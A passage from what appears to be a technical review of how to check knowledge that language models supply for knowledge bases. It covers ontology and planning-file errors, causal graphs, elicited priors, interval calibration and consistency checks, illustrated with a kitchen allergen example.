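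Haurel and colleagues then looked for ways to spot bad programs automatically and with little compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all 100 programs and listed 477 problems, and the researchers designed four scores to detect the common types. The figure for each score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen program with the problem below a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

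- Use of an agreed vocabulary: 0.823
- Syntax errors per clause: 0.816
- Clauses that play no part in reaching the diagnosis: 0.775
- Variables that nothing in the rule connects to a value: 0.726

These results are moderately good, but they measure agreement with Claude, which the researchers found had mislabelled some programs. They also come from the same programs used to design the scores.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations for stating, for example, that every margherita is a pizza with a mozzarella topping. Typical errors involve the words "some" and "only". "Has some mozzarella topping" requires at least one such topping, while "has only mozzarella topping" rules out other toppings but is also true of a pizza with no topping. The same problem causes the faulty kitchen rule to assign all 14 allergens to a dish without ingredients.

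Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou (2024), in *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation*, tested whether ChatGPT-4 could find these errors in 30 statements from a well-known teaching ontology about pizza. Half were correct, and in the others a restriction was missing or of the wrong type. ChatGPT-4 saw each statement in three notations, together with the matching item from a menu, and judged 92.2 percent correctly.

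| Notation or judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Close to plain English (Warren's wording) | 96.7% |
| Close to plain English (Rector's wording) | 93.3% |
| Turtle, a machine-readable format | 86.7% |
| Individual people, all notations | 92.6% |
| Majority vote among people | 100% |

The model found every missing restriction, but when a statement used the wrong type of restriction, it named the error correctly only 73 percent of the time. In a separate skills test, it missed the point of the empty pizza example in every version of a question about a pet lover without pets.

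This result is much better than the 55 percent in Text2World, but the task was easier. The errors came from a short list of types, the prompt gave worked examples, and pizza toppings require no special knowledge. People built the ontology, so the experiment does not show how well models build their own.

### Checks that suit formal text

A parser catches missing brackets and malformed clauses, and a type checker catches terms of the wrong kind. Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) counted the errors that such checks found in planning domains written by GPT-4, in *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*. Of these errors, 37 percent were arguments of the wrong type and 26 percent were variables that the action had not declared. Their program sent each error back to the model with an explanation and a suggested repair.

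A type checker can catch some errors of meaning if the builder defines the types narrowly. If the relation "contains" accepts only a food as its first argument and an allergen as its second, the checker will reject `contains(almond, marzipan)`. It can't catch swapped arguments when both have the same type. If `replaces(oat_milk, milk)` means that oat milk can stand in for milk, the reversed version also passes, and the system may suggest milk to a guest who asked for a dairy-free alternative. A type checker also can't detect that a fact uses "contains" where the food's label has "may contain".

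A program can also find faults such as disconnected variables, as in the rule `contains(Dish, almond) :- has_ingredient(Cake, marzipan).` The rule uses `Dish` in one place and `Cake` in the other, so if any cake has marzipan, it implies that every dish contains almond. Prolog prints a warning but still loads the file, so a script that ignores warnings will miss the fault.

A reachability test checks whether the goal can be reached. In the version by Smirnov and colleagues, a planner tries to solve the problem. If the planner fails, a program looks for preconditions that don't hold at the start and that no action brings about. In the kitchen, it would find that frying is impossible if no fryer starts out clean and no action cleans one. In five runs on each of five domains, the goal was reachable in every run for the three simpler domains. It was unreachable in one run for a household domain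 and in four for a domain about changing a tyre.

The test detects conditions that are too strict and missing effects that a later step needs, but it misses conditions that are too loose, because dropping a requirement makes a goal easier to reach. This is a serious gap, since missing preconditions are among the most common errors in Text2World. A plan validator does not solve this, because it checks the plan against the same faulty file. Smirnov and colleagues say that their checks do not guarantee a correct model, and they leave its meaning for a person to review.

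Translating the formal text back into plain language makes such errors visible to people who don't read code. A cook, for example, would probably notice that "almond contains marzipan" is backwards. Mycin provided such translations for its users in 1974, and language models can now translate whole files. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-5 turns PDDL domains into English manuals that describe every action. The higher scores for plain wording in the pizza experiment also suggest that errors are easier to find in English.

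A fixed template always translates the same code into the same words, but a language model may write the more plausible sentence, "marzipan contains almond", and so hide the error that the reader was supposed to find. A template's wording can still be ambiguous. "A dish contains whatever its ingredients contain" could describe both the correct kitchen rule and the faulty one. A reader can also approve every sentence without noticing that an exception is missing.

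Some systems use a language model to compare the formal file with the original description. In the chain described in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), a file must first pass a parser, a check against the domain, a planner and a plan validator. The model then makes the comparison and must point to specific evidence for each objection. The paper also tests whether a file means the same as a reference file, but only afterwards and only in domains that have a program written for this test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that there is normally no reference for a new subject. This survey also cites an older benchmark, Planetarium, on which over 96 percent of the PDDL was syntactically correct but at most 34.2 percent had the right meaning.

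To check what the rules do, the builder writes test queries with known answers, runs them after every change and investigates any mismatch. These queries can catch all the errors in the kitchen examples, including a dropped exception if one of the queries depends on it. "Does the Battenberg cake contain almond?" exposes both the reversed fact and the rule that requires every ingredient to contain the allergen. "Do marzipan fruits contain almond?" exposes only the reversed fact if marzipan is their sole ingredient, because "any ingredient" and "every ingredient" are then equivalent.

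The choice of questions therefore matters more than their number. A sensible minimum for each rule is one case where it should apply and a very similar one where it should not, such as chips from a separate fryer and chips from the shared one. Agent2World automates part of this testing. One agent writes tests from the description, and another tries out the finished model to find actions it wrongly allows.

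The expected answers for the tests should come from a label, a cook or another source outside the model. If the same model writes both the knowledge base and the tests, it can repeat an error in both, such as listing tahini as made from peanuts, and the test will still pass.

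## Causes, probabilities and effect sizes

To predict what will happen if a cook changes something, a reasoning system needs to know things like whether a shared fryer causes allergic reactions, how likely a portion of chips is to carry prawn traces, and how much each batch of prawns adds to those traces. Checking this kind of knowledge takes experiments or statistics, whereas checking whether Worcestershire sauce contains fish only takes reading the label.

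### Direct causes, indirect causes and association

In the kitchen's causal graph, the shared fryer is a direct cause of prawn traces in the chips because a single arrow leads from the fryer to the traces. It is an indirect cause of a guest's allergic reaction because the path to the reaction goes through the traces.

Two things can also be correlated without either causing the other. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig et al., 2023) uses the example of chocolate and Nobel prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79, and national wealth is a reasonable explanation for both. If the Swiss ate twice as much chocolate, they would not win more prizes. A causal claim is about what happens when somebody intervenes, so a system that stores this correlation as a causal link will wrongly recommend eating more chocolate as a way to win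 prizes.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which smoking damages the lungs, and the damage leads to respiratory disease. An arrow from smoking to disease is correct if the graph contains only those two variables, but wrong if it also includes lung damage, because the effect passes through the damage. A checker therefore can't judge a triple like (smoking, directly causes, respiratory disease) without the full list of variables.

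### Too many arrows

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on six published causal graphs. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked whether the first directly causes the second and how confident the model was, from 0 to 100. With five prompt styles, this came to about 2.5 million questions. Every "yes" added an arrow to the model's graph.

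The models drew far too many arrows. These are the averages for the five larger models.

| Graph | Completeness: true arrows found | Accuracy: drawn arrows that are right |
|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | 83% | 61% |
| River Status | 60% | 22% |
| COVID | 55% | 41% |
| Coal Gasifier | 51% | 7% |
| Hepar2 | 59% | 9% |
| Munin1 | 48% | 2% |

When the published graph had only an indirect path from the first variable to the second, the models called the link direct 40.0 percent of the time. When the published arrow ran from the second variable to the first, they accepted the reversed arrow 36.0 percent of the time. They claimed a direct link for 28.2 percent of all other pairs without an arrow. The models gave a confidence of at least 80 for 81 percent of the indirect links they called direct and 85 percent of the reversed arrows they accepted.

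Kumar and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that two things are causally related but misjudge whether the link is direct or which way it runs. The rate of false arrows was higher for indirect links than for other pairs on all six graphs, which supports this conclusion. But the 28.2 percent rate for other pairs is worse for a knowledge base, because these pairs are so numerous that they account for nearly nine in ten of the false arrows. The pooled percentages mostly reflect Munin1, a medical graph with 186 variables that supplied more than four fifths of the questions. Its variables all have code-like names, which give a model less information than everyday names would.

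The number of arrows a model draws depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model's knowledge. In a follow-up on four graphs, the researchers replaced the two yes-or-no questions about each pair with a single choice between one direction, the other direction and no direct link. Llama 3.3 70B found 8 percent of the true arrows with the separate questions and 80 percent with the single one. However, its graphs were further from the published ones than with the separate questions, because it added so many false arrows. On Munin1, it drew an arrow for 91 percent of the pairs that had none in the published graph.

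Some of the arrows counted as false may be defensible, because each graph has only one published version and other experts might have drawn it with more or less detail. The study also did not include the leading commercial models.

### The parrot argument

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models cannot be causal, however large they get. They start from a theorem that observations alone, without causal assumptions, cannot determine what causes what. But text also states causal facts directly. A researcher can infer that altitude lowers temperature by measuring temperatures on many mountains, or can read it on Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia gets the fact only from the text. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, this is because its training text contained the fact. They call such models "causal parrots".

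They concede that the conjecture is nearly impossible to prove, because someone would have to trace the answers back to the training text. Their experiments instead tested how well models answer causal questions. GPT-3 correctly answered 61 percent of the questions about everyday physics and 45 percent of those about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-4 answered all the causal chain questions correctly, but the researchers suspected that its training data included their questions, some of which they had already published.

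GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". No training text records what a Quab causes, so these answers count against the strict form of the conjecture. However, the questions supplied the causal links, so they tested logic rather than knowledge of the world.

Even if the conjecture is right, recalled knowledge can be useful. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, point out that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones. A model that only recites could still save the scientist the work of filling in the links among the familiar ones. Recitation is even less of a problem for someone building a knowledge base, since the purpose is to collect what people already know, and human specialists also learned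 much of their causal knowledge from books. However, a model that only recites will repeat popular false claims about causes, and it will have nothing to recite about a question nobody has studied.

### Memorized graphs and new ones

If models recite memorized material, a test on a famous graph may measure only whether that graph was in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of well-known test graphs and their variables, and asked for the arrows. It reproduced three small graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake) perfectly, but its F1 was only 0.44 on the larger Child graph and 0.49 on Alarm. Kumar and colleagues checked whether models were familiar with their six graphs. They found signs of familiarity in five models, but only for AsiaM, the graph on which the models did best.

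Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that groups of experts had published after the cutoff date of the models' training data. They compared a language model with the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method. PC starts with a link between every two variables and removes a link if the two are unrelated once other variables are held constant. It then works out the directions of as many remaining links as the data allow. They also combined the two methods by preventing PC from removing any link the model had proposed. They scored each method using F1.

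| Graph | Variables | Language model | PC | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The same language-model method scored 0.93 on the old Asia graph. The combination did best on all four new graphs, though it was of no practical use on the largest. It keeps the model's mistakes because PC can't delete them. On the respiratory graph, it raised completeness from the model's 45 percent to 80 percent but lowered accuracy from 90 to 64 percent. Where the original measurements were unavailable, the researchers simulated data from the experts' graph, so the results may not carry over to messier real data.

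Human experts might not score close to 1 on these graphs either. Five specialists drew the Alzheimer's graph separately and disagreed substantially. The final version kept every arrow that at least two of them had drawn.

### Asking for the order instead

Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking models and people for a causal order instead of a graph. A causal order is a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Smoking comes before respiratory disease whether or not lung damage is on the list, so the order of any pair doesn't depend on which other variables are included.

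They support the proposal with a proof about a perfect expert, who knows every cause and effect in a subject but is asked about only two variables at a time. If an interviewer asks whether smoking causes respiratory disease, the expert correctly answers "yes", and the interviewer draws an arrow straight from smoking to disease, leaving out lung damage. The finished graph has one false arrow for every indirect effect. A chain of ten variables, each causing the next, ends up with 36 false arrows alongside the nine true ones, although the order of the variables is still entirely correct.

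A causal order is enough for some purposes. To estimate the effect of smoking, an analyst has to compare smokers with non-smokers who are otherwise alike. The analyst can do this by adjusting for every variable that comes before smoking in the order, if the data include every common cause. The order can also guide a statistical method that uses data to determine which possible arrows are real.

Unlike a perfect expert, a real model may answer that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, which makes it impossible to put the variables in causal order. GPT-3.5's answers about pairs of variables from Child, a 20-variable graph, contained more than 3,000 such cycles. To reduce them, Vashishtha and colleagues asked about three variables at a time and told the model to avoid cycles. Each pair came up in many questions, so they took a majority vote, had GPT-4 break ties and dropped the least certain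 arrows. The resulting order for Child contradicted only one true arrow. On a graph about nerve pain, however, 13 of the 22 variables had no place in the order.

The researchers also gave the questions to 15 people with some university training in science or engineering but none in causality. People's answers about pairs also contained cycles on two of four small graphs, and asking about three variables at a time eliminated the cycles. The orders from people's three-variable answers contradicted no true arrows on three graphs and an average of 1.33 on the fourth. GPT-3.5's orders contradicted none on two graphs and one on each of the other two. The people's graphs were closer to the published ones in three of the four cases. The comparison was unfair to both sides, because the researchers used the true graph to break ties in the people's answers, and the models had probably seen these graphs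 in training.

Asking for the order solves the problem of indirect links but not of reversed ones, and the models in Kumar and colleagues' test accepted 36 percent of the reversed links. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, reduce the effect of such errors by having eight statistical algorithms propose the links and asking an expert only about doubtful links and about directions on which the algorithms disagree. Their expert was a program that gave the right answer a fixed share of the time, so the experiment tests the procedure, not any language model's knowledge.

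### A prior with one coefficient

A causal graph shows that cooking prawns in the fryer leaves traces in the chips, but not how much each batch adds. That amount, the effect size, appears as a coefficient in a regression model, which predicts an outcome by adding up the contributions of several variables.

Suppose a language model estimates that each batch adds 3 milligrams of prawn protein to a portion of chips, with a standard deviation of 1. This is a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity that someone sets before using the data at hand. A few laboratory tests then give 5 milligrams, with a standard error of 2. Bayesian statistics combines the two numbers by weighting each with 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. The weights are 1 for the prior and 0.25 for the tests, so the result is

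(1 × 3 + 0.25 × 5) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 3.4

More tests reduce the influence of the prior. If the tests still give 5 but the standard error falls to 0.5, their weight rises to 4 and the result to 4.6. The model's stated uncertainty matters as much as its estimate. If it had given a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the first few tests would have moved the result only from 3 to 3.03.

### Favourable results

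Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, used language models to supply such priors for medical prediction. They asked for a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, repeated the request in 100 different wordings and combined the answers into one distribution. They compared the result against a weak prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coefficient. On all six datasets, a prior from at least one of the three models they tested gave the best predictions.

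One dataset was private, so the models can't have seen it. It held sensor readings from the homes of 78 people with dementia, and the task was to predict urinary tract infections. Labelling is slow because a professional has to analyse a urine sample for each label. With the elicited prior, the predictions reached their peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with the weak prior.

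In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities instead of coefficients. A Bayesian network is a graph with a table for each variable. The table gives the probability of each of the variable's states for every combination of states of the variables with arrows into it. They took eighty published networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business, removed the probabilities and had models fill them in. GPT-4o's tables were significantly closer to the originals than tables that gave every state the same probability. GPT-4o did better when asked about each state separately than when asked for a whole row of the table at once. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without extended reasoning.

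The estimates were most useful in combination with a little data. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's probability as if it came from α imaginary cases:

p = (α × q + c) ÷ (α + n)

Here q is the model's probability, n is the number of real cases, and c is the number in which the event occurred. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 that chips from the shared fryer carry prawn traces, and the builder sets α to 10. If 12 of 20 tested portions carry traces, the combined probability is (3 + 12) ÷ 30 = 0.5. If 120 of 200 do, it is 0.59, close to the 0.6 from the data alone.

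GPT-4o's estimates combined with three cases came closer to the published networks than 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best. On nine real prediction tasks with ten training cases each, adding the model's estimates raised average F1 from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for a simpler type. Nafar and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the eighty networks in training.

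### The 2026 audit

Comparing a language model's prior with a weak one can make the model look better than it is. Statisticians have long used priors centred on zero, with a width taken from the data, and these are harder to beat. In November 2026, Zou and Liu compared such priors with ones from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* The table gives prediction errors with 20 training cases, averaged over 100 random selections. Gemini supplied the prior for New York, and Claude supplied the other three.

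| Data | Weak prior | Best zero-centred prior | Language model's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| California house prices, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 |

Capstick and colleagues also used the diabetes data, with the same kind of weak prior for comparison. Using the language model reduces the error by 13 percent relative to that prior but by less than 1 percent relative to the best zero-centred prior, so nearly all of the apparent gain was available without a language model.

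Zou and Liu regard only the 5.8 percent gain for New York as clear. The gain shrank to 2.2 percent with 50 training cases and disappeared with 100. On the real California data, the language model's prior was 25 percent worse because of a few extreme houses. Without them, the prior had the smallest error of all.

The New York data contain 1,434 sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training had ended, so it can't have memorized them, though it may still have learned that larger homes cost more. Zou and Liu replaced the variables' names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on to find out where the gains came from. Claude then gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 every time, which is the weak prior. All the information came from the names, so a builder who sends a model a spreadsheet with coded column headings will get nothing useful.

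Three further problems tested whether the model can work out effects it has not read about. The coefficients came from known formulas, such as the one for pressure loss in a pipe, but the prompt gave only the setting and the range of each variable. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave irrelevant variables a coefficient of exactly zero, but its effect sizes were inaccurate. The model may well have memorized the formulas, but it still had to derive the coefficients from them, which is more than we would expect if the parrot argument were right.

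### Why twenty answers are no better than one

Averaging helps if errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the models' errors, whether they repeated the same prompt, reworded it or compared Claude with Gemini. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Asking in 100 wordings, as Capstick and colleagues did, is therefore mostly wasted effort.

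Treating each answer as new evidence does harm. Twenty independent estimates would justify dividing the standard deviation of a single estimate by about 4.5. But if all twenty share the same error, the builder ends up with a narrow prior around a wrong number. Zou and Liu recommend averaging the answers without reducing the uncertainty. The general formula for correlated sources is covered with the other consistency checks.

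Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report the overall association between a variable and the outcome, while the task needed a regression coefficient, which gives the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. For example, homes with more rooms tend to be larger, and larger homes cost more, but an extra room in a home of the same size makes the rooms smaller and may add nothing to the price. This mistake explained 97 percent of the squared error on the California data. Drawing a direct arrow for an indirect effect is a similar mistake, since it also ignores the other variables. Telling the models to hold the other variables fixed did not solve the problem.

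### Choosing the weight from the data

A builder who doesn't trust the model's stated uncertainty can keep its estimate and let the data determine how much weight it gets. Zou and Liu choose the width of the prior that makes the observed data most probable. For a single coefficient, this comes to

prior variance = (data estimate − model's estimate)² − (standard error)²

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the laboratory tests had given 9 milligrams instead of 5, again with a standard error of 2. The model's estimate of 3 is then off by much more than measurement error would explain. The formula gives a variance of 36 − 4 = 32, which leaves the prior little weight, and the combined estimate is 8.3. With the model's own standard deviation of 1, it would have been 4.2.

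If the tests give 5, the gap of 2 is no larger than the standard error, so the variance is zero and the estimate stays at 3. That places a lot of trust in one comparison, but in practice the method uses one width for all the coefficients, so a single chance agreement has less effect.

Zou and Liu tested this on a problem with random true coefficients, where the model's estimates could only mislead. Choosing the prior's width from the data cut the harm to about a quarter of what it had been. That figure applies only when harm is measured against the weak prior, which happened to suit this problem unusually well. On the benchmarks where the model's estimates were good, predictions were 0.5 to 2.5 percent worse with this method than with the model's own stated uncertainty.

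They then tried 18 outside problems, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 training cases, the model's prior beat the best zero-centred one on six problems, by 1.7 to 7.4 percent. It was within about 4 percent on eight and 8.8 to 57 percent worse on four. On one of those four, an air quality dataset, estimating the prior's width from the data reduced the shortfall from 17.5 to 4.3 percent. Mixing the model's prior with the weak one, and giving more weight to whichever fitted the data better, was safer still. The mixture's error was never more than 7.5 percent above that of the best alternative. Most of these results come from the small Gemini model, so a stronger one might do better.

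### Intervals that are too narrow

A model can also express uncertainty as an interval. If it gives 95 percent intervals for 100 quantities, about 95 of the intervals should contain the true value.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 43 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10 percent. More reasoning widened the intervals but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value. On health questions, the models tended to guess far too low, with a median of 18 percent when the true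 median was 40 percent.

Asking for more certainty may not make a model's intervals more reliable either. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used estimation puzzles from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, whose answers are powers of ten. On average, 99 percent intervals from several small models contained the answer 65 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63 percent of the time when the prompt asked for 90 percent certainty, 59 percent at 95, and 64 percent at 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only some of the possible answers, and so leaves out extreme values whatever level the prompt requests. These models are old and small, but the newer ones in Hobor and colleagues' study were also badly overconfident.

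A builder can correct the intervals with conformal prediction, which measures how far a model's past answers have missed. Hobor and colleagues use a version of this method.

1. The builder collects questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face, and asks the model for an estimate and a 95 percent interval for each.
2. For each question, the builder divides the distance between the estimate and the true value by the width of the interval.
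3. The builder sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of questions. With 39 questions, this is the 38th.
4. For a new question, the corrected interval extends from the estimate by that score times the original width in each direction.

Suppose the score is 2, and the model estimates that 30 percent of chip shops use one fryer for everything, with an interval from 25 to 35. The interval is 10 points wide, so the corrected one extends 20 points on each side of the estimate, from 10 to 50. It is four times as wide, and so much less informative, but it accounts for the size of the model's past errors.

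This correction brought most groups of questions close to 95 percent. The typical score was between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues say this makes the intervals grow two to five times, but their formula applies the score in both directions, which makes them four to ten times as wide. They also recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. The formula needs at least 19, because with 15 it uses the 16th score, which doesn't exist. With 19 to 38 known answers, it always picks the largest score, so a single bad miss sets the width of every interval, and their own groups had at most 30.

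Epstein and colleagues instead move both ends of every interval outwards by the same amount. After this adjustment, the 99 percent intervals contained the true answer about 99 percent of the time. The method suits their puzzles, where all answers are on one scale, but not a mixture of percentages and salaries.

Both versions guarantee coverage only on average and if the new questions resemble the old ones. A correction based on salaries may not hold for allergens, and coverage can average 95 percent overall but be much lower for regional dishes.

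Neither study asked people the same questions, so neither shows whether a specialist would do better. Human experts are often overconfident too, which is why careful elicitation begins by training them in probability. Hobor and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people became less biased when they were unsure, but language models became more biased. Models have the practical advantage that they will answer dozens of calibration questions, which few specialists would sit through.

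## Checks without outside evidence: consistency, confidence and agreement

A builder without labels, specialists or reference works can still use a script to check a model's statements for consistency, confidence and agreement. Consistency means that the model gives the same answer however the question is worded and doesn't contradict itself. Confidence is the probability the model attaches to a statement. Agreement means that several models give the same answer. Each check can expose errors, but a false statement will pass all three if the model repeats it consistently and with high confidence, and other models make the same mistake.

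### Answers that change with the wording

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a question's wording affects a model's answer. GPT-4.1-mini reworded questions from four tests, and automatic filters removed versions that were too close to the original or had changed its meaning. Thirteen models then answered every version with randomness switched off, so that only the wording could change the answer. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-4.1 got right. SimpleQA has short, difficult factual questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.

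| GPT-4.1 was right in | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wording | 49.2% | 85.7% |
| The original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% |
| Every wording | 25.0% | 58.5% |

An ordinary accuracy score does not show this instability. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA averaged 37.4 percent across all the wordings, within a point of its score on the original questions, because it gained about as many correct answers through rewording as it lost.

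The any-wording figure suggests that better prompts could get more facts out of the model, though every extra wording is also another chance to guess right. Keeping only the answers that stay the same in every wording would remove unstable answers, but many stable ones are wrong. On about 70 percent of the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1 got the same grade (right, wrong or declined) in every wording. It was right every time on 25 percent of the questions and declined only about a tenth, so it must have been wrong in every wording on roughly a third. The grades don't show whether it gave the same wrong answer each time, but where it did, a rewording test would have accepted the error.

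Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own rewordings of a question before answering it, and report that this helped six of seven models. They counted only right answers, but someone building a knowledge base also needs to count wrong ones, because some models declined far less often with this method. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent and its wrong answers from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so the share of its answers that were right fell from 19 to 15 percent. GPT-4.1 gained slightly, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones.

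### Contradictions and how to repair them

If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, so contradictions can expose errors without outside evidence. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) looked for such contradictions using 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For each text and label, it asked separately whether the label applied and whether it did not. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, answered "no" to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs.

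That count comes from the probabilities of the model's first token. When Li and colleagues had the same model write out its probabilities as numbers, both answers fell on the same side of 50 percent in only 57 pairs. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, had 32 such pairs. A builder who finds many contradictions should therefore try another way of reading the answers before concluding that the model's knowledge of the subject is inconsistent.

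A program can pass such a consistency test without any knowledge. For example, if it gave every label a probability of one third and every denial of a label a probability of two thirds, its answers would never contradict each other.

When a model's answers contradict each other, one method decides which to give up by solving an optimisation problem. It assigns a weight to each answer, usually based on the model's confidence, and to each rule that connects the answers. A solver then labels each answer true or false, looking for the combination that overrides answers and rules with the least total weight. BeliefBank, a research system from 2021, did this with a language model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants. Some of its successors also use a model to judge which answers contradict each other, instead of relying on hand-written rules.

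Suppose the kitchen model gives four answers about Worcestershire sauce:

- The sauce contains anchovies (weight 8).
- Anchovies are fish (weight 9).
- The sauce does not contain fish (weight 4).
- The sauce is suitable for vegans (weight 2).

The builder adds two rules, each with a weight of 20. The first is that if the sauce contains anchovies and anchovies are fish, then the sauce contains fish. The second is that if the sauce contains fish, it isn't suitable for vegans. The four answers break the first rule, so the solver compares the possible ways to resolve the conflict.

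| Repair | Weight overridden |
|---|---|
| Keep all four answers and break the rule | 20 |
| Accept that the sauce contains fish and is not vegan | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Drop the anchovies | 8 |
| Deny that anchovies are fish | 9 |

The repair that changes the least is also the correct one. The system now records that the sauce contains fish, so it warns the guest with the fish allergy about the Welsh rarebit.

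If the model had been less sure of the anchovies, the same procedure would have made things worse. With a weight of 5 instead of 8, dropping the anchovies becomes the repair that gives up the least weight. The knowledge base then says that the sauce has no anchovies, has no fish and is suitable for vegans. These statements are consistent, but all three are false. The error occurs because the fish and vegan claims, which are false but support each other, together outweigh the true claim about anchovies. Without the vegan claim, the correct repair would give up a weight of only 4 and would still be chosen.

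Constraint repair also can't correct an error that doesn't contradict anything else in the system. For example, the false entry that tahini contains peanut is consistent with the rest of the kitchen system unless the builder also asked what tahini is made of. Constraint repair misses omissions too, because a fact the model never stated can't contradict anything.

### How much a model's confidence is worth

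The weights in that repair came from the model's confidence. A builder can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, using token probabilities if the provider reveals them, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back.

Good confidence scores are calibrated and discriminate between true and false statements. They are calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the statements given 80 percent confidence are true. They discriminate if true statements tend to score higher than false ones. If half the statements in a collection are true, a model that gives each one 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which statements to keep.

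*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested calibration on Wikidata facts, using models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each model was given a subject and a relation and chose the object from a list. With a single wording, most models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 points for Gemma 3 12B and 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Averaging confidence over five wordings reduced the gaps to 5 and 3 points. A wording that led to a different answer counted as zero in the average, so unstable answers got lower confidence scores. This makes rewording more useful as a source of confidence scores than as a pass-or-fail test. But a crawl has no list of possible answers, so calibration there may be worse.

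Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer by 16 points when measured by the probability of the reply "True", by 18 when the model gave a percentage, and by 27 when it chose from phrases such as "very high". The effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 70B the difference in stated percentages was under 2 points.

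A builder can use this by presenting each triple in a new conversation as someone else's claim. In the experiment, this brought confidence closer to accuracy, but the test favoured any method that lowers confidence, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, and three quarters of those options were wrong. The improvement could be smaller in a knowledge base where most entries are true. If confidence falls equally for true and false statements, their ranking stays the same, so a filter that keeps the top-ranked statements will let through the same share of errors.

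Training models to follow instructions contributed more to the overconfidence than the chat format did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this training increased the average calibration error by 13 points compared with base models, and that adding the chat format increased it by less than 3 more. Most builders use instruction-trained models with the chat format.

Token probabilities may not be the best signal even where they are available. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods of judging a claim using only a model, across nine datasets. Methods based on output probabilities often did worse than classifiers that read the model's internal states. Those classifiers need labelled examples for training and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't usually give. They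 can also lose accuracy on text unlike their training examples, as did the probes that Haller and colleagues tested.

### What a threshold gains and loses

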